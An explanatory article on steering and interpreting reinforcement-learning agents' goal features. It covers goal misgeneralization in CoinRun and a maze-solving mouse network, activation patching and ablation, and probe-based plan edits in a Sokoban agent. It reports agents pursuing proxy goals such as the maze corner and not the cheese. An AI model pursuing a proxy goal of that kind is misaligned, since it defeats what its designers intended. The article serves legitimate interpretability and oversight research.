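# Partial steerability as evidence about how completely an agent's goal features have been found

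## What it means to edit an agent's goal and see it redirected

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward. Training makes actions that led to reward more likely. Nobody writes a goal into the program, so if it ends up heading reliably for something, researchers have to find out what that is by watching the agent in new situations or by looking inside it.

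A *goal feature* is a part of a network's internal activity that seems to represent the agent's goal. To test whether they have found one, researchers make an *edit*, changing that activity while the network runs but leaving its learned weights alone. The edit has *redirected* the agent if the agent then acts toward the target the edit specifies instead of the one it would have pursued. Often an edit redirects the agent in some environments or decisions but not in others. This is called *partial steerability*, and what it proves about the agent is not obvious.

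### Policy networks and activations

A policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability, depending on what the agent observes. A policy network is a neural network that computes those probabilities. The best-studied example for this section is a maze-solving network. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later analysed it in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The network takes in a 64 by 64 pixel colour image of a maze containing a mouse and a piece of cheese. It outputs a probability for each of five actions, which are the four moves and staying put. It has no memory, so each decision depends only on the current image.

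Between input and output sit layers, and each layer does simple arithmetic on the numbers from the layer before. In the notation of *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026), which edits a small policy network of a plainer type, layer $l$ computes

$$h_{\text{pre}}^l = W^l h_{\text{post}}^{l-1} + b^l, \qquad h_{\text{post}}^l = \text{ReLU}(h_{\text{pre}}^l),$$

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The weights $W$ and $b$ stay fixed once training ends. The numbers $h$ are the *activations*, and they change with every image.

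The maze network has fifteen convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image and computes how strongly the filter responds at each position. The resulting grid of numbers is a *channel*. About halfway through the network, there are 128 channels of 16 by 16 numbers each, or 32,768 activations. Because a channel roughly preserves the maze's layout, a person can see, for example, that its large values are where the cheese is.

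The last layer produces a score for each output, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If there are two outputs and one scores 2 higher than the other, its probability is about 88%. The maze network has fifteen outputs for its five actions, and adding the probabilities of the outputs that stand for the same move gives the probability of each action. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the blog post that preceded the paper by Mini and colleagues, attributes the extra outputs to Langosco's team using one architecture for several games. An edit halfway through the network changes some numbers, which the remaining layers process as usual, so it changes the probabilities of the moves rather than picking one directly.

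### Goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in unfamiliar surroundings but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They contrast this with a capability failure, in which the agent fails to act competently. Their first demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. The reward was correct, but getting the coin and going right had earned exactly the same reward in every training level.

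Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they then placed the cheese at random, the agent still went to the corner.

They also tried to define "the wrong goal" in a way that can be computed. For each path $\tau$ that the agent takes, they compare $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, its probability under a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward, with $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, its probability under a mixture of arbitrary policies. They count a behavior as goal misgeneralization when reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. In a toy gridworld, this gave a 0.9999 probability of goal-directedness to a policy that walked to the goal's old position, and 0.07 to one that got stuck when its starting point changed. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in anything larger.

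More varied training helps, but some agents need more variation than others. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicates the result, reports that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to make the agent follow coins anywhere. The maze agents kept using location as a proxy for cheese until the region where cheese appeared in training was quite large. Mini and colleagues chose a network from the middle of the range of region sizes, trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right five-by-five block. It heads for the cheese in some mazes, for the corner in others, and occasionally for neither.

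Watching behavior can settle some questions about such an agent. To test whether the CoinRun agent was heading right or heading for the wall at the end of the level, Langosco's team made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times. But a clean experiment like this isn't always possible, and it doesn't show how the network produces the behavior, which is why researchers are interested in edits.

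### Kinds of edit

The crudest edit is to set an activation value by hand. The researcher picks a channel whose large values track the cheese and writes a large positive number at another position, where they want the mouse to go. Mini and colleagues did this to a single activation, and the mouse often went there.

A *steering vector* is a list of numbers, one for each activation in a layer, that the researcher adds to that layer's activations as the network runs: $h \leftarrow h + s v$, where $v$ is the vector and $s$ is its strength. A common way to get $v$ is to subtract the activations in one run from those in another. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* gives an example with two activations. If they are (1, 3) with cheese in the maze and (0, 2) without it, the "cheese vector" is (1, 1), and subtracting it from the activations in later runs should make the cheese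 matter less. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) lists more complex versions, in which a feedback controller adjusts the vector's strength or the vector switches on only for certain inputs. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) trains a second policy to choose the edits to a frozen robot controller as it runs.

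*Activation patching* replaces some of a network's activations with values copied from another run, rather than values the experimenter makes up. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The experimenter runs the network on a source input and saves its activations, then runs it on a second input while overwriting chosen activations with the saved ones, and observes how the output changes. For the maze, the source might be a run with the cheese in the lower left. The choice of source determines what the test can detect. In the paper's language-model example, patching from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" finds the parts that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt finds the parts that process the language.

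*Ablation* removes a feature, usually by setting its activations to zero or to their average over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching where possible, partly because it tends to push the network less far from its ordinary activity. Patching can still push it outside that activity, because even though the network produced each copied value itself, the combination of copied and original values may be new.

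A related technique changes the weights. *Understanding RL Vision* edited the weights of a CoinRun agent to blind it to certain hazards, then checked that those were the hazards that now made it fail. Changing weights sometimes works where editing activations doesn't. In *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, steering vectors failed to redirect an agent in Craftax, a Minecraft-like game, but replacing between 500 and 50,000 of its roughly five million weights with weights from copies trained on other tasks made it perform about as well as the copies. So an agent may have goals, in some loose sense, without any goal feature that the usual search can find.

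### Sufficiency and necessity

A feature is *sufficient*, in a given situation, if changing it alone changes what the agent does. It is *necessary* if the behavior breaks down without it. Setting a feature's value by hand, adding a steering vector, and patching in a new target all test sufficiency. Ablating a feature tests necessity, as does corrupting it with a patch in an otherwise successful run. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither property implies the other, and simple arithmetic shows how much the two can differ.

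In a hypothetical example, the mouse is at a fork with the cheese on the right. The network adds three numbers, and the mouse goes left if the total is positive and right if it is negative. Two of the numbers are cheese features, each worth +1 when the cheese is on the left and −1 when it is on the right. The third is a pull toward the corner, which varies from maze to maze and is +0.5 here. The total is 0.5 − 1 − 1 = −1.5, so the mouse goes right, to the cheese.

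If a researcher patches one cheese feature with its value from a run where the cheese was on the left, the total becomes 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5 and the mouse goes left. Patching either feature has this effect, so each looks like the one that controls the mouse. If the researcher instead ablates one feature by setting it to zero, the total is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the mouse still goes right. Ablating either feature gives this result, so neither looks important.

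*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves the general version for networks that add up contributions in this way. Patching a feature changes the total by the difference between the feature's values in the two runs, while ablating it changes the total by its value in the current run. Neither quantity limits the other, so when features are redundant, patching can overstate each feature's importance and ablation can understate it.

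In real networks, some components do little until another one fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work on language models in which such backups made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. For reasons like these, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, lists four results needed before anyone claims to have found the mechanism: patching restores the behavior, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples not used in the search.

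### Feature completeness and goal completeness

The corner pull can take values other than +0.5. The table gives the total at the same fork for three mazes that differ only in that pull. In all three, the cheese is on the right and the edit is meant to send the mouse left.

| Corner pull | No edit | One cheese feature edited | Both cheese features edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | −1.5 (right) | +0.5 (left) | +2.5 (left) |
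| −0.5 | −2.5 (right) | −0.5 (right) | +1.5 (left) |
| −3 | −5 (right) | −3 (right) | −1 (right) |

Researchers have reached *feature completeness* for a goal when they have found all the internal features through which that goal affects behavior. They have reached *goal completeness* when they have found all the goals or drives that move the agent. Either is possible without the other. A team that has located both cheese features but doesn't know that the corner also attracts the mouse is feature-complete for cheese but not goal-complete. Its edit works in two mazes out of three, and it can't explain the failure in the third. Another team might know from the mouse's behavior that both cheese and the corner attract it, but have located only one cheese feature. That team is goal-complete but not feature-complete for cheese, and its edit works in one maze out of three. If it had tested only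 mazes like the one in the top row, its edit would have worked 100% of the time with half of the cheese features still missing.

It is hard to be sure that all of an agent's goal features have been found, because the agent can keep drives from earlier training that aren't evident from the latest stage. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to pursue one kind of object and then another. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for shapes and colours that the second stage never rewarded.

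There is also some dispute about what counts as a feature of a goal. A commenter on the maze blog post asked why it described one cheese-tracking channel as part of the mouse's motivation, when the channel might instead encode a belief about where the cheese is. The reply was that motivation must eventually reduce to mechanical parts like this one, and that changing where the agent "thinks" the cheese is counts as retargeting its cheese-seeking. The commenter was mainly worried about smarter agents, whose plans might not follow predictably from an edited belief. The distinction matters less for the mouse, as long as redirection is understood to mean only that the mouse goes to a new place. Nobody has shown that it wants a new kind of thing.

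### The puzzle of the 60% edit

Suppose an edit sends the mouse to the chosen target in 60% of mazes. If random edits of the same size do far worse, the edited feature has some influence over where the mouse goes. The failures in the other 40% can be interpreted in more than one way.

Perhaps the edit fully moved the target of one goal, but a competing drive, such as the pull toward the corner, determined where the agent went in the remaining mazes. Perhaps the researchers found only some of the goal features, and the ones they missed kept pointing at the real cheese. Or perhaps the edit put the network into an *off-distribution state*, a pattern of activity that it does not produce on ordinary inputs, and the later layers responded erratically. This last possibility is realistic. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) measured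 steering vectors that worked in two language models and found them 77 and 26 times as large as the change that the models' own activity typically undergoes.

If competing drives cause the failures, the researchers may have found every cheese feature and still lack goal completeness. If they have missed some cheese features, they lack feature completeness, however much they know about the agent's other goals. If the edit puts the network into unnatural states, the failures reflect the edit more than the agent, and both questions stay open. The 40% failure rate may also have more than one cause, since the same edit could be outweighed by the agent's drive toward the corner in one maze and disrupt the later layers in another.

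## The maze agent that could be redirected only part of the time

In a maze-solving mouse agent, Mini and colleagues found internal activity that tracks the cheese's location. When they changed this activity to send the mouse to places they chose, it went only some of the time. Their experiments produced several percentages, most of which measure something other than success rates, although they look like them.

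The network has 3.5 million parameters and trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated mazes. The mouse started in the bottom-left corner and earned a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese. Mini's team then studied how the mouse behaved when the cheese could also be outside the top-right block that held it during training.

### Predicting where the mouse will go

The mazes have no loops, so only one shortest path joins any two squares. In many mazes, the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner start out together and then split at a square called the *decision square*. If a maze has no decision square, the cheese is on the way to the corner and the mouse doesn't have to choose.

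From 10,000 random mazes, Mini and colleagues kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had cheese outside the training block. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so someone who always guessed "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that estimates the probability of an outcome from a few measurements. They used three distances:

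- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The regression predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of held-out mazes, reducing the share of wrong guesses from 28.6% to 17.6%. The mouse was less likely to get the cheese when any of these distances was longer.

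The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. The regression is 77.3% accurate with this distance alone. Leaving it out lowers accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the other variables lowers it by less than one point. For example, in one maze from the blog post by Mini and colleagues, the mouse goes four squares out of its way for cheese near the corner. In another, it won't go two squares out of its way for cheese farther from the corner.

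It is odd that the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese would matter, since the mouse can't walk through walls. An agent that simply preferred to be rewarded sooner would care only about the number of steps. The paper takes this as a sign that being visually close to the cheese prompts the mouse to pursue it. But this effect has the weakest evidence of the three. Peli Grietzer, one of the paper's authors, reports in a follow-up post on the mouse's behavior that dropping this distance as a predictor did not reduce accuracy in a second batch of 10,000 runs.

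Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues more than one goal and that features of the maze affect which one it pursues. The regression is good evidence that the choice between cheese and corner isn't random, but it doesn't show how many goals the network has. Peli Grietzer's post describes a single formula that might also fit, in which the mouse gains some value every turn for being near the corner and a fixed amount for reaching the cheese, and discounts later value. Grietzer doubted that such a formula would pass a proper test but hadn't run one.

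Under either description, the unedited mouse fails to reach the cheese in more than a quarter of these mazes, so even an edit that perfectly imitated moving the cheese would fail about as often.

### How the researchers found eleven cheese channels

The search for goal features started with the cheese vector. When the researchers subtracted it, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. According to the blog post by Mini and colleagues, Grietzer then looked through the channels that the vector affected and noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. Setting the whole channel to zero weakened the mouse's pursuit of cheese slightly but reliably, and seemed to change nothing else. The team then checked the other channels in that layer by moving the cheese around, and found that the values in 11 of the 128 channels visibly followed the cheese.

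Inspecting channels by eye can find only those whose activations look like a map of the cheese's location. If the network also stored that location in a less recognizable form, such as a pattern spread thinly over many channels, this method would have missed it. So the eleven channels are the obvious ones, and the network may have other cheese features.

Other agents may not have such obvious channels. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* examines a smaller network trained on Heist, a game in which the agent collects up to three keys in a fixed order before reaching a gem. In the later convolutional layers, the same channels responded to all the keys and to the gem, at different strengths, so no target had a separate channel.

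### Patching in a different cheese location

Mini and colleagues hypothesized that the eleven channels affect the mouse only by carrying the location of the cheese. This hypothesis can be tested with activation patching, which replaces the channels' values with values from another maze. If the other maze has its cheese in the same place, the mouse should behave as before, even though the walls are different. If the other maze has its cheese somewhere else, the mouse should act as if the cheese were in that location.

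In a test on 200 mazes, the patch changed the mouse's most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the other maze had cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

The patch may have worked in some of the other 60% of cases without changing the most likely move. If the right-hand branch at a fork leads to both the real cheese and the new location, even a perfect patch will leave the best move unchanged. The move also won't change if the mouse was already heading for the corner and the new location is too far away to attract it. Judging the 40% figure would require moving the real cheese to the same new locations and counting how often the most likely move changes. If it changed 45% of the time, the patch would be reproducing nearly all of the effect of moving the cheese, compared with about half if it changed 80% of the time. The paper doesn't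 report this figure.

The 40% may also be an overestimate, because it counts any change in the most likely action, even one that doesn't lead toward the new location. And if the hypothesis were exactly right, the 11% should have been close to zero. Either the channels carry some information besides the cheese's location, or combining activations from two mazes disturbs the network. Some of the 40% probably has the same cause. The researchers accept that the channels weakly affect behavior through something other than the cheese's location.

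In the individual mazes in the paper's appendix, the mouse was harder to redirect when the patch came from a maze with its cheese far from the route to the top-right corner. When that cheese was in the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right anyway.

Mini and colleagues also ran a version of *causal scrubbing*, which tests a claim about what a part of a network depends on by randomizing everything else. In 30 mazes, they computed the action probabilities at every open square before and after patching, and averaged the size of the change. For comparison, they patched eleven other channels chosen at random.

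| Channels patched | Other maze has cheese in the same place | Other maze has cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The location of the cheese matters for the cheese channels and hardly at all for the others, as the hypothesis predicts. But the 0.88% change is a problem for the hypothesis. It is 70% as large as the 1.26% change, so most of the change occurs even when the patch has the cheese in the right place. It is also larger than the change from patching random channels, which the hypothesis does not cover. Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, thought the results were somewhat weaker than they should have been if the hypothesis were true.

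Mini and colleagues offer two explanations in their blog post. One is that they probably picked channels with an unusually large influence on the mouse, so altering them in any way has a larger effect. Channel 55 alone gave changes of 0.18% and 0.31%, while channel 52, chosen at random, gave 0.06% in both conditions. This could explain why 0.88% is higher than 0.60%, but it doesn't support the claim that the channels carry only the cheese's location.

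The other explanation is that the average covers every open square, so large changes at a few important forks are averaged out by tiny changes everywhere else. This seems right, and it is a good reason to rely more on the test at the decision square. As a compromise, a commenter suggested weighting each square by how often the mouse would be there.

### Writing in a target by hand

Patching requires a second maze with cheese in the right place. Mini and colleagues also tried a much simpler edit. They set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the position corresponding to the square where they wanted the mouse to go, and left the layer's other 32,767 activations alone. They chose 5.5 by trying different strengths on a single maze. The mouse often headed for the chosen place, but it sometimes ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

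This edit leaves the real cheese's positive values in channel 55, so the channel marks two places. In a variation described in the blog post, Mini and colleagues also overwrote the rest of the channel with a uniform negative value. Redirection worked about as well as before, and the real cheese became slightly less attractive.

To measure redirection over whole mazes, the team removed the cheese, targeted each open square in turn, and computed the *normalized path probability*:

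$$P = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_t)^{1/t}$$

Here $t$ is the number of moves on the shortest path from the start to the target, and $p_1, \ldots, p_t$ are the probabilities the network gives those moves. Their product is the probability that the mouse follows this path exactly. Taking the $t$-th root converts the product into an average probability per step, so that squares don't score lower just because they are farther away. For a path of two steps with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the normalized path probability is 0.6.

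In 13 by 13 mazes, the average over all open squares was 0.647 when Mini and colleagues edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set one activation to +1.0 in each of the eleven channels. The eleven-channel edit also did better than stronger single-channel edits, so its advantage doesn't come only from the strength of the edit.

Both figures are per-step probabilities, not the share of trials in which the mouse reached the target. If every step has a probability of 0.647, the mouse has only a 1.3% chance of walking ten steps without a deviation. At 0.695 per step, the chance doubles to 2.6%, although the paper describes the improvement as slight. But a mouse can also step back and then continue to the target, and the measure doesn't count that as a success. The average also includes squares on the way to the top-right corner, where the mouse would probably have gone without any edit. The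 share of trials in which the mouse reached its target could therefore be well above or below 65%.

The team then repeated the measurement with an unedited network and real cheese on each target square. The *natural ceiling* is the success rate researchers get by moving the real target without editing the network. Real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits did. The paper shows this comparison in heatmaps but doesn't state the average for real cheese in the text.

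Mini and colleagues infer from the gap that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they haven't identified. They had removed the cheese from the edited runs, so it couldn't have drawn the mouse away from the target. Other drives, such as the attraction to the corner, could still have competed with the edit. But those drives were also present when real cheese drew the mouse to the target more often than the edit did, so they can't fully explain the gap.

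The edit must have lacked something that real cheese provides. That could be the activity of cheese features outside the eleven channels, as the paper concludes. But the edit may also have poorly imitated the activity in the eleven channels, since real cheese doesn't produce a single value of exactly +1.0 in each. The heatmaps alone can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Redirection also became harder as the target got farther from the path between the start and the top-right corner. When the researchers edited a subset of seven cheese channels, the average normalized path probability was about 0.9 for squares on that path and below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away. The unedited mouse rarely visits those distant squares either, so they divided each edited probability by the unedited one. The ratio stayed above 1 at every distance, which means the edit made the mouse more likely to go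 even to distant targets, though it usually still didn't reach them.

### Estimates for two corners

A commenter on the blog post by Mini and colleagues asked how often, in the largest mazes, an edit could send the mouse to the top-left or bottom-right corner, and how often the unedited mouse would go to real cheese in those corners. Turner answered only the first question, guessing that changing about eleven activations would work roughly 50% of the time for the top left and 14% for the bottom right, but said nobody had run the statistics.

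The more important unanswered question is how often the mouse reaches a location when real cheese is there, since that rate is the natural ceiling for redirection. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* partly answers this for the same network. The unedited mouse reached real cheese in the bottom-right corner in about 40% of 1,000 mazes measuring 15 by 15. The rate rose to 52% after an edit zeroed a channel near the end of the network whose high values push the mouse upward. In the largest mazes, 25 by 25, the mouse almost never reached cheese in that corner.

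If Turner's guess of 14% applies to the largest mazes, the edit would attract the mouse better than real cheese does. That would be surprising, so the guess may have been too high. Turner described the edit as "locally retargeting" the mouse, which may be easier than getting it to the corner. In a 15 by 15 maze, 14% would be about a third of the natural ceiling.

### Steering vectors that work in one direction

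The edits described so far move the mouse's target. Mini and colleagues also used steering vectors to make the mouse more or less likely to head for the cheese or the corner. In 100 mazes, they measured the probability that the mouse's move at the decision square would lead toward each one.

Subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse much less likely to move toward the cheese, but adding it had no effect. In *Maze-solving agents*, Turner introduced a similar vector for the top-right corner. To make it, the researchers opened up a maze so that the mouse could reach the extreme top right, then subtracted the network's activations in the original maze from those in the altered one. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to go there. Changing the strength of either vector made little difference. Subtracting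 the cheese vector while adding the corner vector produced both effects.

Grietzer suggested that the cheese vector controls whether the network registers cheese at a particular place. Subtracting it stops the network from registering the cheese, while adding it has no effect because the network has already registered the cheese. If so, a vector computed in one maze should work in another only when the cheese is in nearly the same place. Mini and colleagues found that it does transfer when the two positions are within about two squares of each other. In some mazes, subtracting the vector also changed behavior in the same way as removing the cheese from the image. In a few it didn't, so the explanation is only approximately right. Random disturbance doesn't explain the effect, since adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse's behavior somewhat incoherent.

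The corner vector is harder to explain. The paper hypothesizes that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner, and that the vector raises it. But if so, subtracting the vector should lower that priority. Perhaps the vector instead represents an open path to the extreme top right. In a maze without such a path, there would be nothing to subtract.

These results show that a failed edit can be misleading. If the team had only tried adding the cheese vector, they would have seen no effect and might have concluded that the vector had nothing to do with the cheese.

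### A belief about the cheese or a motivation to get it

The steering results are also relevant to the dispute over whether channel 55 encodes a motivation to get the cheese or only a belief about where it is. Grietzer's account of the cheese vector suggests a belief. If the vector represented how much the mouse wants cheese, adding it should have made the mouse seek the cheese more strongly, but it didn't.

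Turner answered the commenter's question mainly by defining "motivation" broadly enough to include such a channel. Grietzer's reply, in the comments on the post by Mini and colleagues, relies more on evidence. Grietzer argued that different cheese channels seem to start different computations, each of which favors going to the cheese under slightly different conditions. Editing channel 88 has nearly the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 affects the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. If the eleven channels were copies of a single belief, editing them would probably have more similar effects. This is some evidence for Grietzer's view, though the team said they didn't yet understand how the rest of the network uses any of these channels.

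Another commenter proposed an experiment that could help, which was to subtract a cheese vector at different layers. Subtracting it from the input image erases the cheese from the picture. The commenter expected subtraction to keep working in the layers where the network is still interpreting the image, and to stop at the layer where it begins to plan its moves. If channel 55 came before that layer, it would look more like part of the mouse's perception.

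The answer affects how successful an edit to these channels could be. If they only record where the cheese is, a perfect edit would move the cheese's apparent location without making the mouse any more drawn to cheese relative to the corner. The mouse would ignore the edited location as often as it ignores real cheese in the same place. In the largest mazes, an edit targeting the bottom-right corner would then almost always fail, even if the researchers had found every cheese feature in the network.

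## How redirection success is measured and what one figure hides

The rate at which an edit redirects an agent depends on what researchers count as one trial, which targets they choose, how strong they make the edit and what they accept as success. These choices can change the rate a great deal even when the agent and the editing method stay the same.

### Steps, decisions and episodes

Suppose a mouse has a ten-step path to its target. Seven steps run along corridors, where it always goes the right way. The other three are forks, where an edit sends it the right way 80% of the time. The mouse then completes the whole path only 51% of the time, because 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51. For the same behavior, the average per step, calculated like the normalized path probability, is 94%.

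Mini and colleagues measured a probability of 0.695 per step for their eleven-channel edit. At that rate, the mouse would complete a ten-step path about 3% of the time. Completing it 60% of the time would require a probability of 0.95 per step.

But 0.695 is an average over many targets, and the targets may differ. If the mouse always walked straight to 69.5% of the targets and never walked straight to the others, the average would still be 0.695, and the mouse would complete 69.5% of the paths. So for ten-step paths, the same per-step average is compatible with completing anywhere from 3% to 70% of them. Only the rates for individual targets or mazes can show the actual share.

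### Two agents that score 60%

Averaging over environments causes a similar problem when success is scored per episode. Suppose researchers test an edit on two agents, running each agent ten times in each of 100 mazes. Each agent goes to the chosen target in 600 of its 1,000 runs. The *all-or-nothing agent* goes there every time in 60 of the mazes and never in the other 40. The *coin-toss agent* goes there about six times out of ten in every maze.

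Neither the overall rate nor a test that runs each maze once can distinguish these agents. Running each maze ten times makes the difference obvious, because the coin-toss agent would succeed in all ten runs in less than 1% of mazes and fail in all ten in about one maze in 10,000.

The all-or-nothing agent has the same network and receives the same edit in all 100 mazes, so differences between the mazes must determine why the edit succeeds in only 60. Researchers can look for these differences by fitting a regression to maze features, as Mini's team did for the unedited mouse. They might find that the corner attracts the agent more strongly in the 40 failures, that a missed goal feature matters only in those mazes, or that the edit is too weak or too strong for them.

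For the coin-toss agent, maze features would not predict success in a regression. The edit has only partly shifted the probabilities of the moves, by about the same amount everywhere, and the outcome depends on which moves the agent samples. In a given maze, an agent that always takes its most likely move either reaches the target every time or never does, so its failures must always be explained by something in the environment.

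### Edits to a Sokoban agent's plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, report some of the highest redirection rates for a trained agent, and their experiments show how much the comparison matters. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it must push four boxes onto four targets in an 8 by 8 grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The agent's network has three layers and carries activity from one step to the next.

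The team trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a concept from the network's activations. One kind of probe uses a square's 32 activations to predict whether the agent will step onto that square later, and from which direction. Another predicts whether the agent will push a box off the square, and in which direction. Each possible answer, including "never", has its own list of 32 weights. Adding the "never" weights to a square's activations should make the network represent that square as one the agent won't use.

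The experiment used 50 specially designed levels. In 25, the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and in the other 25, it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. Reflecting and rotating each level gave eight versions, for a total of 200 levels of each type. Without an edit, the agent takes the short route. The edit added "never" to the squares of the short route at every step, and added a direction to the start of the long route until the agent set off along it.

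Bush's team counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. This criterion is strict, since an agent that started on the long route and then got stuck would count as a failure. They repeated the test with five independently trained probes, and again with five sets of random weights of similar size.

The edit changes the agent's route but not its final goal, which is still to put every box on a target. The success rates therefore measure how well the team could control the agent's plan, which may be easier than giving it a new goal.

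### Comparing an edit with a baseline and a ceiling

A raw success rate is hard to interpret without the natural ceiling and a *baseline*, which is the success rate with no edit, or with an edit of equal size to randomly chosen features. A normalized score places the edit between the two:

$$E = \frac{\text{edit} - \text{baseline}}{\text{natural ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

A score of 0 means the edit did only as well as the baseline, 1 means it did as well as moving the real target, and a negative score means it did worse than the baseline. The table gives the rates Bush and colleagues measured, with the standard deviation over the five probes in brackets. The values of $E$ use the random weights as the baseline and assume a ceiling of 100%.

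| Route | Layer | Trained probes | Random weights | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | 1 | 94.6% (±0.5) | 33.7% (±32.7) | 0.92 |
| Agent's | 2 | 90.1% (±1.9) | 29.8% (±36.8) | 0.86 |
| Agent's | 3 | 98.8% (±0.0) | 27.8% (±37.9) | 0.98 |
| Box's | 1 | 56.2% (±1.4) | 31.5% (±13.9) | 0.36 |
| Box's | 2 | 72.7% (±1.1) | 30.9% (±25.8) | 0.60 |
| Box's | 3 | 80.6% (±2.4) | 4.1% (±5.4) | 0.80 |

The choice of baseline matters most for the box's route in layer 1. The unedited agent takes the short route, so the no-edit baseline is about zero, and using it would give an $E$ of 0.56 instead of 0.36. That baseline shows how much the edit changed behavior. The random baseline is more relevant to a claim of having found a feature, because it shows how much of the change came from the particular weights the probe learned.

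The random baselines are very uncertain. For the agent's route in layer 3, the five success rates average 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, which is possible only if at least one set of random weights redirected the agent in roughly 70% of levels. If the baseline moves up or down by one standard deviation, $E$ for the box's route in layer 1 ranges from 0.20 to 0.47. For the agent's route in layer 3, $E$ is still 0.96 with a baseline one standard deviation higher, because the edit succeeded in almost every level.

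Random weights may work because the levels offer only two routes and the edit alters every square of the short one. Anything that disrupts the plan for the short route could therefore leave the long one as the only option. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism that might explain this. In the Sokoban network it studies, negative values at obstacles spread back along a planned path and erase its last few steps, so another plan can emerge. Random weights that happened to resemble an obstacle might have the same effect, though this is a guess.

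The ceiling of 100% is also an assumption. Researchers could measure the actual ceiling by putting a wall across the short route and counting how often the unedited agent solves the level by the long route. If it did so in 90% of the box levels, $E$ for layer 3 would rise from 0.80 to 0.89.

The normalized score $E$ still depends on whether success is measured per step or by arrivals at the target. Suppose the probability of each step toward a target is 0.5 with no edit, 0.7 with the edit and 0.8 with the real target moved there. Then $E$ is 0.67 per step. The probabilities of taking ten such steps in a row are 0.001, 0.028 and 0.107, which give an $E$ of only 0.26. The maze study measured all three conditions, but as per-step averages, so a score based on them could be much higher than one based on arrivals.

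### What the Sokoban averages leave out

The 56.2% for the box's route in layer 1 is an average over levels. The agent could always succeed in some levels and always fail in the rest, succeed about 56% of the time in every level, or do something in between. If every level had an independent 56% chance of success, the rate over 200 levels would typically vary by about 3.5 points between runs. The five probes varied by only 1.4 points. In layer 2, they varied by 1.1 points, when independent chances would give about 3. Five probes are too few to be sure, but this suggests that the outcome was nearly fixed in many of the levels. If so, it would be worth finding out what the failures have in common.

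It also makes the rates less precise than they look. The ±1.4 reflects only variation between probes, not variation from which levels the team happened to design. The 200 levels come from 25 designs, with eight versions of each. If all versions of a design succeed or fail together, the standard error of the 56.2% is about 10 percentage points.

The main results used the probes' weights at their original size. Bush and colleagues also scaled the weights up and down and varied the number of squares on the long route that received a direction, from none to three. Edits that were too weak or too strong succeeded less often. Editing more squares helped weak edits and hurt strong ones. The team attributes the failures of strong edits to off-distribution states. The best strength may differ from level to level, so using one strength everywhere could by itself produce an all-or-nothing pattern.

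Success fell for both kinds of route when the edit left out the "never" part and kept only the directions on the long route, and it fell much more for the agent's route than for the box's. So the rates above 90% for the agent's route depend heavily on discouraging the short route. With only two routes available, discouraging the short one is almost the same as choosing the long one. In an open maze with dozens of possible destinations, discouraging one would not determine which of the others the agent chose.

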